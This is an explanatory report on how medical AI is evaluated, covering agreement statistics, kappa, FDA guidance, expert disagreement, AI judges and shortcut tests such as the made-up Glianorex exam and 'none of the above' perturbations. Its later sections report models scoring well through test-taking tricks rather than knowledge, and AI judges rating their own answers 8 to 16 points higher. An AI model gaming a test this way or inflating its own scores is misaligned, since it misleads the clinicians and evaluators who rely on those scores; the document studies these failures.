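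According to the earlier version, the researchers chose only patients whom the hospital had admitted. If an emergency doctor had wrongly sent the woman with the sore calf home to rest, she wouldn't have been in the study. The experiment therefore can't show how often the AI would have caught or made such a mistake. The two comparison physicians specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine.

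Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* but called the press release too optimistic for describing the task as "emergency room decisions". The study's scoring counts a list with "muscle strain" first and "blood clot" fifth as a success if the patient has a clot, regardless of what a patient who saw the list would do.

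Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the start-up Atman Labs, object in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that even the triage notes were structured documents written by clinicians. The nurses who wrote them had already asked some questions and decided which answers to record. This is a strong reason not to treat the result as evidence about a chatbot that patients use alone, but it doesn't count against using a model to give doctors a second opinion, which is the task the experiment imitated.

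### Cases in which the AI has to ask for the facts

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft describe a benchmark meant to test information gathering directly. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. A system would find out whether the woman with the sore calf had travelled recently only if it asked.

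The 304 hard cases come from the New England Journal of Medicine, and answers are compared with the diagnosis the journal published. The patients were real, but the encounters are simulated. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, a second model makes up a plausible result. Physicians checked 508 of the second model's responses and found eight that might be a problem and none that gave away the diagnosis.

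Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One member looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help. In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO's most accurate setting got 85.5% of cases right, and a group of 21 physicians got 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians were not given access to the textbooks and colleagues they would have at work.

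The version that Science published in October 2026 partly addresses this. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, by the Korean journalist 박 (2026), reports that general physicians got 22% right without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, while MAI-DxO got 83%. Letting doctors look things up shrank the gap from 61 points to 47. They still couldn't consult colleagues, and in a hospital, specialists or teams would usually handle cases this difficult. A doctor who sees one such patient in a career may not be a useful benchmark for MAI-DxO.

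The study's other comparison, which used records of patients admitted through US emergency departments, is more relevant to ordinary care. MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The physicians couldn't see or examine the patients, so their low score is probably not a good estimate of how often emergency doctors are wrong at work.

MAI-DxO's accuracy figure doesn't show how many of its errors were dangerous. The benchmark uses another language model to grade each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The figure counts a 3, which means a major error in an otherwise reasonable answer, as wrong in the same way as a 1, which means that acting on the diagnosis would probably lead to harmful care.

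*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an experimental AI agent, in a copy of a hospital record system where it could question a patient, order tests, prescribe drugs and arrange surgery or admission. The cases came from real emergency patients in a US research database, but a language model played the patient, using the history in the clinical notes. On 311 of these cases, MIRA's diagnosis was right 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions were right 78.1% of the time, and a second group, mostly residents, was right 71.1% of the time.

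Every case in that comparison involved one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or a clot in the lung, a much narrower range than clinicians see in an emergency department. Sivanathan and colleagues add that a clinician had already taken and tidied every history that the simulated patient recited.

### Matching a doctor and matching a diagnosis

The Kenyan vignettes and the 89% management score measure whether experts approve of an answer, while the results for the Boston patients, MAI-DxO and MIRA measure whether it matches a final diagnosis. Matching a final diagnosis is stronger evidence, because an AI can't do well merely by repeating what a typical doctor would say from the same notes.

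A final diagnosis can still be a doctor's opinion. MIRA's answers were compared with the diagnosis code the hospital recorded at discharge, so a correct answer would count as wrong if the doctors had misdiagnosed the patient. Ferber and colleagues warn that a single label like this can misrepresent performance. This may partly explain why MIRA and the physicians both did worst on pneumonia and urinary infections, which are harder to confirm than appendicitis, where a surgeon usually removes the appendix and can look at it.

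### Why a better system can agree less with doctors

Developers have cited agreement with doctors as evidence for systems such as Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. But if a system is better than the doctors, changing it to agree with them more often can make it worse.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients who have sore calves, and scans later show that 80 of her diagnoses were correct. If a system gives the same answer as the doctor for 98 of the patients, its score can differ from hers only because of the other two, so it must be correct for between 78 and 82 patients. A system that gives the same answer for 85 could be correct for as few as 65 or as many as 95. In general, if the doctor's accuracy is d and the rate of agreement is A, the system's accuracy lies between d − (1 − A) and d + (1 − A). High agreement therefore guarantees that the system is about as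 accurate as the doctor, which is reassuring only if the doctor is accurate.

On Microsoft's hard cases, the physicians with references were right 36% of the time and MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. If both figures came from the same cases, MAI-DxO and the physicians agreed on at most 53% of them. Scoring by agreement with those physicians would have given MAI-DxO a low score, and a perfect score to a system that gave the same answers as the physicians and was wrong 64% of the time.

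Low agreement with doctors isn't a good sign in itself, because the AI could be wrong in every disagreement. Telling who was right requires a reference more accurate than the doctors. Even then, overall accuracy doesn't show whether the AI made mistakes on patients the doctors got right. MIRA was right about 30 more patients than the board-certified physicians were. It could have been right about every patient they got right and 30 others, or it could have been wrong about some of those patients and right about more than 30 that the physicians got wrong.

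Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA's diagnoses with physicians' using McNemar's test, which depends only on the cases that one side got right and the other got wrong. Their exact P value, 0.000287, is what the test gives if MIRA alone was right about 48 patients and the physicians alone were right about 18. MIRA was better overall, but relying on it instead of the physicians would have meant a wrong diagnosis for 18 of the 311 patients whom the physicians had diagnosed correctly. How much this matters for safety depends on what those 18 patients had, because missing a clot in the lung is usually more dangerous than missing a urinary infection.

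## What an agreement percentage can and cannot show

Most people who ask about a symptom aren't in danger, so a system that never treats anything as urgent can still agree with experts on nearly every patient.

### Missed emergencies and Cohen's kappa

Suppose 1,000 people write in about sore calves, and a panel of experts decides that 20 of them are emergencies. A system that tells everyone to rest at home agrees with the panel about the other 980, so its output agreement is 98%. A better system finds 10 of the 20 emergencies, misses the other 10, and raises 10 false alarms. It also disagrees with the panel about 20 people, so its output agreement is the same.

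Cohen's kappa distinguishes these systems by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The formula is κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of cases on which the system and the panel agree. The term e is the share on which they would agree if each called as many emergencies as it actually did but picked the patients at random.

The better system and the panel each label 2% of cases as emergencies. If both assigned labels at random at that rate, they would agree on "emergency" in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases and on "not an emergency" in 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so e is 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. For the system that never labels a case as an emergency, e is 0 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98 = 0.98. Its actual agreement is also 0.98, so its kappa is 0.

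*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. To choose an AI to grade the assistant's answers, its developers compared five candidates with physicians on 6,853 judgements. The physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would have agreed with them 77% of the time. *MAM-AI* reports that the larger open models came close to doing this. They were nearly perfect on criteria the physicians had marked as met and did badly on the rest.

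Kappa also has weaknesses. The statistician Martin Bland explains in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* that it depends on how common each category is. By his formula, two observers who are each right 95% of the time would have a kappa of 0.81 if half the patients were emergencies, but only 0.25 if 2% were. A developer could therefore raise a system's kappa just by adding emergencies to the test set.

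For safety, a bigger problem is that kappa doesn't distinguish a missed emergency from a false alarm. Consider a very cautious system that finds all 20 emergencies but also sends 60 people with strained muscles for scans:

| What the system does | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls an emergency | 20 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Finds half the emergencies | 10 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
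| Finds every emergency | 0 | 60 | 94% | 0.38 |

The cautious system has the lowest agreement of the three and a lower kappa than the system that misses half the emergencies. Most patients would presumably still prefer it, since the downside of its caution is 60 unnecessary scans.

### Accuracy and percent agreement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends how to report results like these in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The guidance covers tests that give a yes-or-no result. It isn't binding and it predates chatbots, but its reasoning applies to any system that sorts patients into emergencies and non-emergencies.

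The guidance defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. A manufacturer that compares its test with a reference standard can report sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. If the manufacturer compares its test with anything less, it calculates the figures the same way but calls them positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement, because nobody has checked which answers are correct.

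The FDA also discourages manufacturers from relying on overall agreement or kappa alone. In its example, two tests each agree with an older method on 552 of 572 people (96.5%), but one has a positive percent agreement of 67.8% and the other 97.6%.

Two tests can agree and both be wrong, as another of the FDA's examples shows. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about seven of those 211, including six who have the condition. Comparing the two tests with each other cannot reveal these shared mistakes. The new test's positive percent agreement is 90.9%, while its true sensitivity is 86.3%.

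The FDA advises against correcting the agreement score by having another expert settle only the cases in which the system and the doctor disagree. In its example, this correction raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the seven cases that both got wrong still count as correct. This procedure can't lower apparent agreement, and even settling the disagreements by coin toss would tend to raise it. An evaluator who wants to know the system's accuracy also has to check at least a sample of the cases in which it agreed with the doctor.

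*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel and colleagues at Google Health, 2021) applies the same rule to AI. It advises developers without a true reference standard to drop claims about accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and to report agreement with whatever they used for comparison. However, the FDA accepts that an expert panel may be able to write clinical criteria that serve as a reference standard, provided it does so independently of the new test's results.

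### What a clean record can show

Even if a system gives no answer in a test that would cause severe harm, its true rate of severe harm could still be well above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* how to find an upper limit for that rate, using a shortcut known as the rule of three.

If the cases are independent and each has probability p of severe harm, the chance of no severe harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

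After 500 cases without severe harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of severe harm is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 6,000 severe harms per million consultations. A study of Doctronic, the system in the Utah prescription pilot, used 500 cases. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without severe harm. If one severe harm occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, so the evaluator needs about 47,000 cases.

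Eypasch and colleagues were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They looked at published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series.

The number of relevant cases can be much smaller than the size of the test. If 2% of the 500 cases are emergencies, the test has only ten chances to miss one. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases, but if the system catches all ten, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on its miss rate for emergencies. A system that misses a quarter of all emergencies would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

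An upper limit isn't a best guess, however. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should combine a clean record with whatever else they know, because using the upper limit out of caution can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a clinic's current practice severely harms 0.3% of patients, and a new system has caused no severe harm in 500 cases, which puts the upper limit on its harm rate at about 0.6%. A clinic that treated 0.6% as the actual rate would reject the system, although the true rate may well be lower than 0.3%. This is a fair point, but developers and critics start with very different beliefs about how dangerous a new model is, and 500 cases may be too few to bring them to agreement.

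All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble future patients. If every vignette about a blood clot mentions a long flight, even 30,000 cases without an error show little about patients who don't mention their flight. Thirty thousand rewordings of the same hundred vignettes provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate patients. The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases gives "an overly optimistic picture" of how a device will perform. Test results can also stop applying if the developer later updates the model or a different group of people starts using it.

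### When the experts disagree

In the calf example, the panel had a single view, but experts often disagree. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, and the rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals. About 94% of the cases had only two graders, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them.

Physicians disagreed more often when cases were incomplete or unclear. When the facts were clear but medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed on only 13% of cases, about the same as in cases with no uncertainty. Evaluators could therefore get more agreement by writing more complete vignettes, but the test would be less like real use because patients' messages often leave things out.

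The breast biopsy figures come from *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), which compared pathologists' readings with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the consensus 75.3% of the time overall, 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for borderline samples. According to HealthDay (2015), the experts' own independent diagnoses were unanimous for only 75% of the biopsies. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread a borderline slide repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

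A system that matched the consensus on 75% of these biopsies would therefore perform about as well as the average pathologist in the study. The same system could score 96% or 48% depending on how many borderline slides the evaluator included. The choice of experts also matters. According to a calculation that Borgohain and Mariathas attribute to Mermel and his co-authors, an AI's measured agreement can fall anywhere between 40% and 100% if a second round of expert labelling would reproduce only 70% of the first.

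Training an AI on expert opinion can pass the experts' disagreements on to it. *On Agreeing with AI* describes an experiment in which eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated how ill the same 60 patients were. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.383. The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and tested all eleven models on new patients. The models agreed with each other even less, with an average kappa of 0.255. A patient's result would have depended heavily on which consultant's ratings the model was trained on.

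Experts can agree more when the question is easier. In *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*, the emergency physician John Lee (2026) discusses a comparison of medical AI tools in which three clinicians scored each answer on a four-point scale. Agreement on the individual scores was poor, between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It became respectable once the researchers reduced the scores to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". This is reassuring for catching bad answers, but the poor agreement on the four-point scale makes small differences between tools hard to trust.

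*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a system relative to how much experts disagree. Seven resident physicians read 360 medical conversations and listed up to three diagnoses for each. In its strictest form, the score is the average agreement between the AI and each physician, divided by the average agreement between pairs of physicians. A score of 1.0 means the AI agrees with the physicians as much as they agree with each other. On the top diagnosis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15 and Llama-405B scored 0.88.

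This is fairer than expecting an AI to match one doctor perfectly, but an AI can score high by giving the most popular answer. Suppose 80% of doctors who read a message would say "muscle strain" and 20% would say "blood clot". Two doctors picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A system that says "muscle strain" agrees with a random doctor 80% of the time, so its score is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18, even if the patient has a clot.

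The score also depends on what counts as the same diagnosis. Kopanichuk and colleagues used software to compare diagnoses, and in one of their examples it matched pelvic inflammatory disease with interstitial cystitis. Pelvic inflammatory disease is an infection of the reproductive organs and interstitial cystitis is a chronic bladder condition, so they need different treatments.

### One mistake, many patients

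Even if a model and a doctor have the same error rate, the model's errors may be distributed differently. Suppose each doctor has a 2% chance of having wrongly learned that a blood clot always turns the calf red, and a model has the same chance. If 1,000 doctors each see 100 patients whose clots cause no redness, about 20 doctors will have the false belief and about 2,000 patients will get bad advice. If one model advises all 100,000 patients, there is a 98% chance that none of them get this bad advice and a 2% chance that they all do. On average, 2,000 patients get bad advice either way, but the model's worst case is 50 times that number.

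A patient whose doctor has a false belief will probably get better advice from another doctor, but asking the same model again may just produce the same mistake. An agreement percentage doesn't reveal this problem, because it is the same whether a system's errors are scattered or all fall on one kind of patient.

Computer scientists call widespread reliance on the same model algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal argument that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors and so lose the benefit of many decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes another of their results, that a shared system can look like the best choice to each institution yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. "Perfectly correlated" is too strong for chatbots, whose answers vary with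 the wording of the question and partly at random. But a mistake that comes from what the model learned could still reach a large share of its users.

Some evidence suggests that doctors vary more than AI models. Kopanichuk and colleagues found that agreement varied considerably more across pairs of physicians than across pairings of a single model with each physician. But *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found the opposite when comparing dermatologists with several AI models. Within each group, members tended to succeed or fail on the same images more often than independent errors would explain, and this tendency was stronger among the dermatologists. That study compared different models with each other, so it doesn't show what happens when everyone uses the same one.

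Doctors also learn from the same guidelines. Lee trained in the 1990s, when the authorities he trusted taught that pain was undertreated and that opioids were less dangerous than the alternatives. He now believes that the prescriptions he wrote on their advice helped start the US opioid epidemic. Frequent agreement also doesn't prove that models share faults. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions a researcher includes, and on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models. On easy questions, for example, good models should all give the same answer.

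The developer may be able to correct a shared mistake for everyone with a single update, whereas somebody would have to find each of the 20 mistaken doctors separately. But the developer has to notice the mistake first, and comparing the model with doctors who make the same mistake won't reveal it.

### AI judges

Few evaluators can afford to have doctors read tens of thousands of answers, so they often use another language model as a judge. HealthBench and Microsoft's diagnosis benchmark do this. Researchers then have to show that the judge is reliable, usually by measuring its agreement with physicians.

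*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQADE, a test of AI judges. Five language models answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians and nine AI judges then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide.

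On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, the best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority view. When the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.709. By this measure, the AI was almost as good a marker as a typical physician on the panel.

A figure like this still depends on which physicians do the checking. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two clinicians checked an AI judge's marks on 100 answers to questions about health records. The judge's kappa was 0.957 with the stricter clinician, who accepted 13% of the answers, and 0.572 with the more lenient one, who accepted 26%. The paper reports 0.957 as its main result because the study plan called for a strict standard. That is reasonable for a study looking for failures, but a reader who saw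 only 0.957 would think the judge's marks were much less open to dispute than they are.

AI judges also tend to score their own answers higher than other judges do. In MedQADE, four of the five models that marked their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. A developer that uses its own model as the judge could therefore make its product look better than it is. To address this, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had a panel of judges from four companies rescore answers that GPT-5.5 had already scored, and used the panel's scores for its main result.

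AI judges are probably least reliable where physicians disagree. *MedKIT* (2026) compared scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the consensus of two clinicians. When the clinicians had disagreed, GPT-4o's scores were three to six times as far from the consensus as when they had agreed. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because no score can be close to both clinicians' scores when those are far apart.

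The physicians in MedQADE often recognised such difficulties and declined to mark the answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed with physicians most, never abstained on any of the 19,000 answers. A judge can therefore agree closely with physicians' marks and still not abstain when they would. If it marks a dangerous answer as correct instead of abstaining, nothing prompts a physician to check it.

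Philipp and colleagues ran these fairly small models with little or no reasoning before each answer, so stronger models might abstain more often. That would help only if the judge abstained on the answers it was likely to get wrong, which the researchers didn't test. They also say their results don't establish clinical safety, since the study used exam-style questions and involved no patients.

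## Experiments that test how the model reaches its answer

A system can get the same agreement score by working out each diagnosis or by picking up on something in the test that usually goes with the right answer. Researchers mostly try to tell the two apart by changing the questions and comparing the answers. A few have also examined a model's internal computations while it was working on a diagnosis.

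### Shortcuts in earlier medical AI

Shortcuts were a problem in medical AI long before chatbots. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project from the 1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned from the records that patients with asthma were at lower risk. They did die less often in the records, but pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals often put them straight into intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

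The team noticed the problem because this model consisted of rules that people could read. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but nobody could check what it had learned, so the team decided not to use it on patients.

In 2018, Zech and colleagues found a different shortcut in neural networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so a network could predict pneumonia well by recognising the hospital system, without examining the lungs. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from hospitals they hadn't trained on. Tests that used only new X-rays from the original hospitals would have missed this problem.

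Another system identified melanoma, a skin cancer, by the ruler in the photograph, presumably because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) cite this example in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, where they test language models for similar shortcuts.

### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

A physician working with Griot's team made up an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its hormones, its diseases and the tests for them. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The two models then wrote 488 four-option exam questions from the textbooks. The researchers gave the questions to more than a dozen models and a sample of 100 to two physicians. Neither the models nor the physicians had the textbooks during the exam, so they had no source for the answers.

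Each physician got 27% right, about what guessing would give. The models averaged 64%.

To find out how, the researchers examined one model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 70%. It still scored 46.5% when they showed it only the four options, so almost half of its advantage over guessing came from the options alone. Its written reasoning gives some idea of how it chose. One answer included the claim that highly specific options "are often correct when other choices are generic". Elsewhere, its reasoning relied on the assumption that a Glianorex disease would behave like real autoimmune diseases, or on made-up facts about which scan works best.

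Some of this is sensible, since a doctor who came across "Glianorexiditis" could infer from the ending that something is inflamed and could reason from similar diseases. But choosing the option that sounds most like an exam answer is a test-taking trick, and it wouldn't help a patient when there is no list of options to choose from.

Such guessing could inflate a real exam score. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and gets 64% of the others right by guessing well. Its score is k + 0.64 × (1 − k), so a score of 95% means it can answer about 86% of the questions without guessing. A person who guessed at random on the rest would have to know about 93% of the answers to get the same score. Good guessing can therefore make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, but it can't produce a score of 95% by itself.

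The 64% may also be higher than models would score on questions written by people, because language models wrote this exam and other language models may recognise their phrasing. Griot and colleagues used two models to write the questions to limit this bias, but they accept that some may remain. Two physicians are also a very small comparison group, and both said they had resorted to guessing.

Models that did better on the real licensing questions also tended to do better on questions about the Glianorex, and scores on one set explained about 60% of the variation in scores on the other. Griot and colleagues suggest that models may be improving on medical exams partly because they are getting better at recognising patterns. This is plausible, but more capable models are usually better at most things, and the same correlation would appear if medical knowledge and skill at guessing had improved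 together.

### Taking away the right answer

Researchers can also look for shortcuts with a perturbation test, in which they change a question so that the familiar answer no longer works. Suppose an exam question about the woman with the sore calf offers rest, stretching, a painkiller or an ultrasound today. If an examiner replaces the ultrasound with "none of the other answers", anyone who knows she needs a scan should reject the other three options and choose the new one.

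Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this to 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set based on the US licensing exam. A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers used the 68 in which the new option was correct. All six models did worse on these than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each fell by between 26 and 37 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%.

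A model that truly reasons could still do worse on the altered version. Bedi and colleagues argue that it should do equally well on both because the medicine hasn't changed, but the task has. The original question only requires picking the best of four options, while the altered one requires judging whether any of the three remaining options is good enough. If one of them were "start a blood thinner", a doctor who would have chosen the scan might reasonably choose the drug instead. The clinician's check should have removed the worst of these cases, but some of the remaining questions could still be harder than the originals.

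Exam habits may also explain part of the drop. Test-takers learn rules of thumb, such as avoiding any option that contains "always" or "never", and many have probably learned to distrust "none of the above" too. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost. If they had lost 15 points, o3-mini's drop would be similar to theirs, and Llama's would still be much larger.

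Recognising patterns isn't necessarily poor medicine. Freiwald, Salimi and colleagues (2014), in *Pattern recognition as a concept for multiple-choice questions*, sorted 4,134 questions from Germany's licensing exam to see how far the exam uses pattern recognition to test applied clinical knowledge. A doctor who recognises a typical blood clot at a glance is using a good pattern, but also needs to notice when a case doesn't fit it.

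### Do newer reasoning models do better?

The two models whose scores fell least in Bedi's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *MediQAl* (2026), a test built from French medical questions, showed a similar pattern when there was one correct option. Ordinary models scored 5.5 points lower on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions about facts and basic understanding, while reasoning models scored about 2 points lower. But when models had to write their own answers, the gap was more than 7 points for both kinds of model.

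Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, found a more worrying pattern in 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their hardest questions came from real cases published in the Journal of the American Medical Association. When they replaced the correct answer with "none of the above", GPT-5.2 chose that option about half the time and a wrong diagnosis or treatment the other half. GPT-4o chose "none of the above" only 30% of the time.

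The wording of the replacement mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 chose the replacement 25% of the time when it was "I don't know", the same rate as random guessing among four options, and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance". Larger models in the Gemma and Llama families were better at finding the right answer when it was listed, but they improved less at rejecting wrong answers when it wasn't. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised the rate of choosing "none of the above" by only 2 to 9 percentage points on average. It also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ordinary questions by 10 to 13 percentage points.

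This matters for safety because a patient's real problem may not be among the possibilities that she or her doctor has considered. But the test is artificial. "I don't know" is an odd answer to expect from a model that has correctly ruled out the other three options. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could also reject all three and suggest a scan, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

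### Seven versions of the same question

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested consistency in *ReMedQA* by putting each question into seven forms. They kept the original and made six variants, each with one change: moving the right answer to position D, removing the letters, replacing the letters with Roman numerals, asking for the three wrong options, swapping the right option for "none of the provided options", or dropping the options and asking for a written answer. A model passed only if it got all seven versions right.

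OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best of the eleven models. It averaged 84.4% across the seven versions of each question, but got all seven right for only 58.0% of questions. MedGemma-4B, a small Google model with medical training, averaged 52.1% and got all seven right for 3.3%. Medical training didn't generally make models more consistent.

These figures make the models look more erratic than they are, because one version lowered them much more than the others did. GPT-5-mini scored between 81% and 91% on six versions and 64% on the one with "none of the provided options". It couldn't have got all seven right more than 64% of the time, so 58% is close to the maximum. MedGemma-4B scored about 6% on that version, which limits its overall result even more. Moving the right answer or changing the labels had little effect on the largest models. Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from the same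 weakness that Bedi and colleagues found, and has the same possible explanations. Cocchieri and colleagues didn't test any doctors either. They also ran the two commercial reasoning models on a low setting to save money, which may have lowered their scores.

The researchers then hid the questions and showed three of the models only the answer options. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model GPT-OSS-120B typically got 40% to 50% right, compared with 25% for guessing. These options came from real medical exams, so AI authorship can't explain all the giveaways in the Glianorex exam. But the models' right answers were inconsistent, and no model got more than 10% of the questions right in every version.

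An informed person could probably do some of this too. Suppose the options are "rest", "stretching", "a painkiller" and "an ultrasound of the leg veins". A doctor who couldn't see the question might guess that it describes a sore leg and tests whether students remember blood clots. The guess takes medical knowledge, even though the doctor knows nothing about the patient.

### Answers without options

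*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) is the newest large test of this kind and used models from 2026. It tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four sets. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7% on MedQA, compared with 87% for human experts in earlier work. On a set from Indian medical entrance exams, they scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for the human experts.

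When the researchers withheld the options and asked for a written answer, the average score of twelve of the models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models with medical training lost the most, 38 and 40 points. GPT-5.6 Luna still did best, answering about two-thirds correctly. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures skill at using the options.

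That is probably true, but a drop of 31 points overstates it. Some of the questions make little sense without their options. For example, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is" has many correct answers. Cocchieri and colleagues removed questions like this and reworded the rest, and a second AI checked whether written answers that matched none of the options were still valid. Under these conditions, GPT-5-mini and the other large models they highlight still got more than 80% right. The two studies used different models and questions, but the gap between their results suggests that the wording of the questions and the strictness of the marking greatly affect scores.

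### Have the models seen the questions before?

MedQA and similar question sets are public and widely copied online, so a model may have seen the questions in training. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so researchers have to look for indirect signs that it has.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models the four answer options from an exam question and asked them to write the missing question. Another AI judged whether the result tested the same thing as the original. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time, and none succeeded more than 27% of the time. When answering the exam questions, the models averaged 81.0% on those they couldn't reconstruct and 88.4% on those they could, whereas a model that relied on memory should do badly on the first group.

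Even a successful reconstruction may not come from memory. An AI reviewer examined 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. Both times, it judged that 107 could have been inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The researchers also gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest. Only 10 of 2,160 completions came close to the original wording when the prompt named the exam, and only 4 when the prompt did not name it.

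These results make word-for-word memorising an unlikely explanation for high scores. A model may still have read many practice questions about sore calves after long flights and learned which answer examiners want. Medical students learn this way too, but it becomes a problem when the practice questions resemble the test much more closely than real patients do.

### Tracing a diagnosis inside a model

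All of these experiments look only at the model's inputs and outputs. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, report a surprising lack of studies on how medical language models reason, and very few researchers have studied what happens inside a model when it makes a diagnosis.

The best-known example is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. The researchers used a second system to break these numbers into "features", each of which tends to become active when the text involves a particular concept, such as a disease. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened which others as the model produced an answer. The graph is only a hypothesis, so they tested it by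 weakening or strengthening features inside the model itself and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

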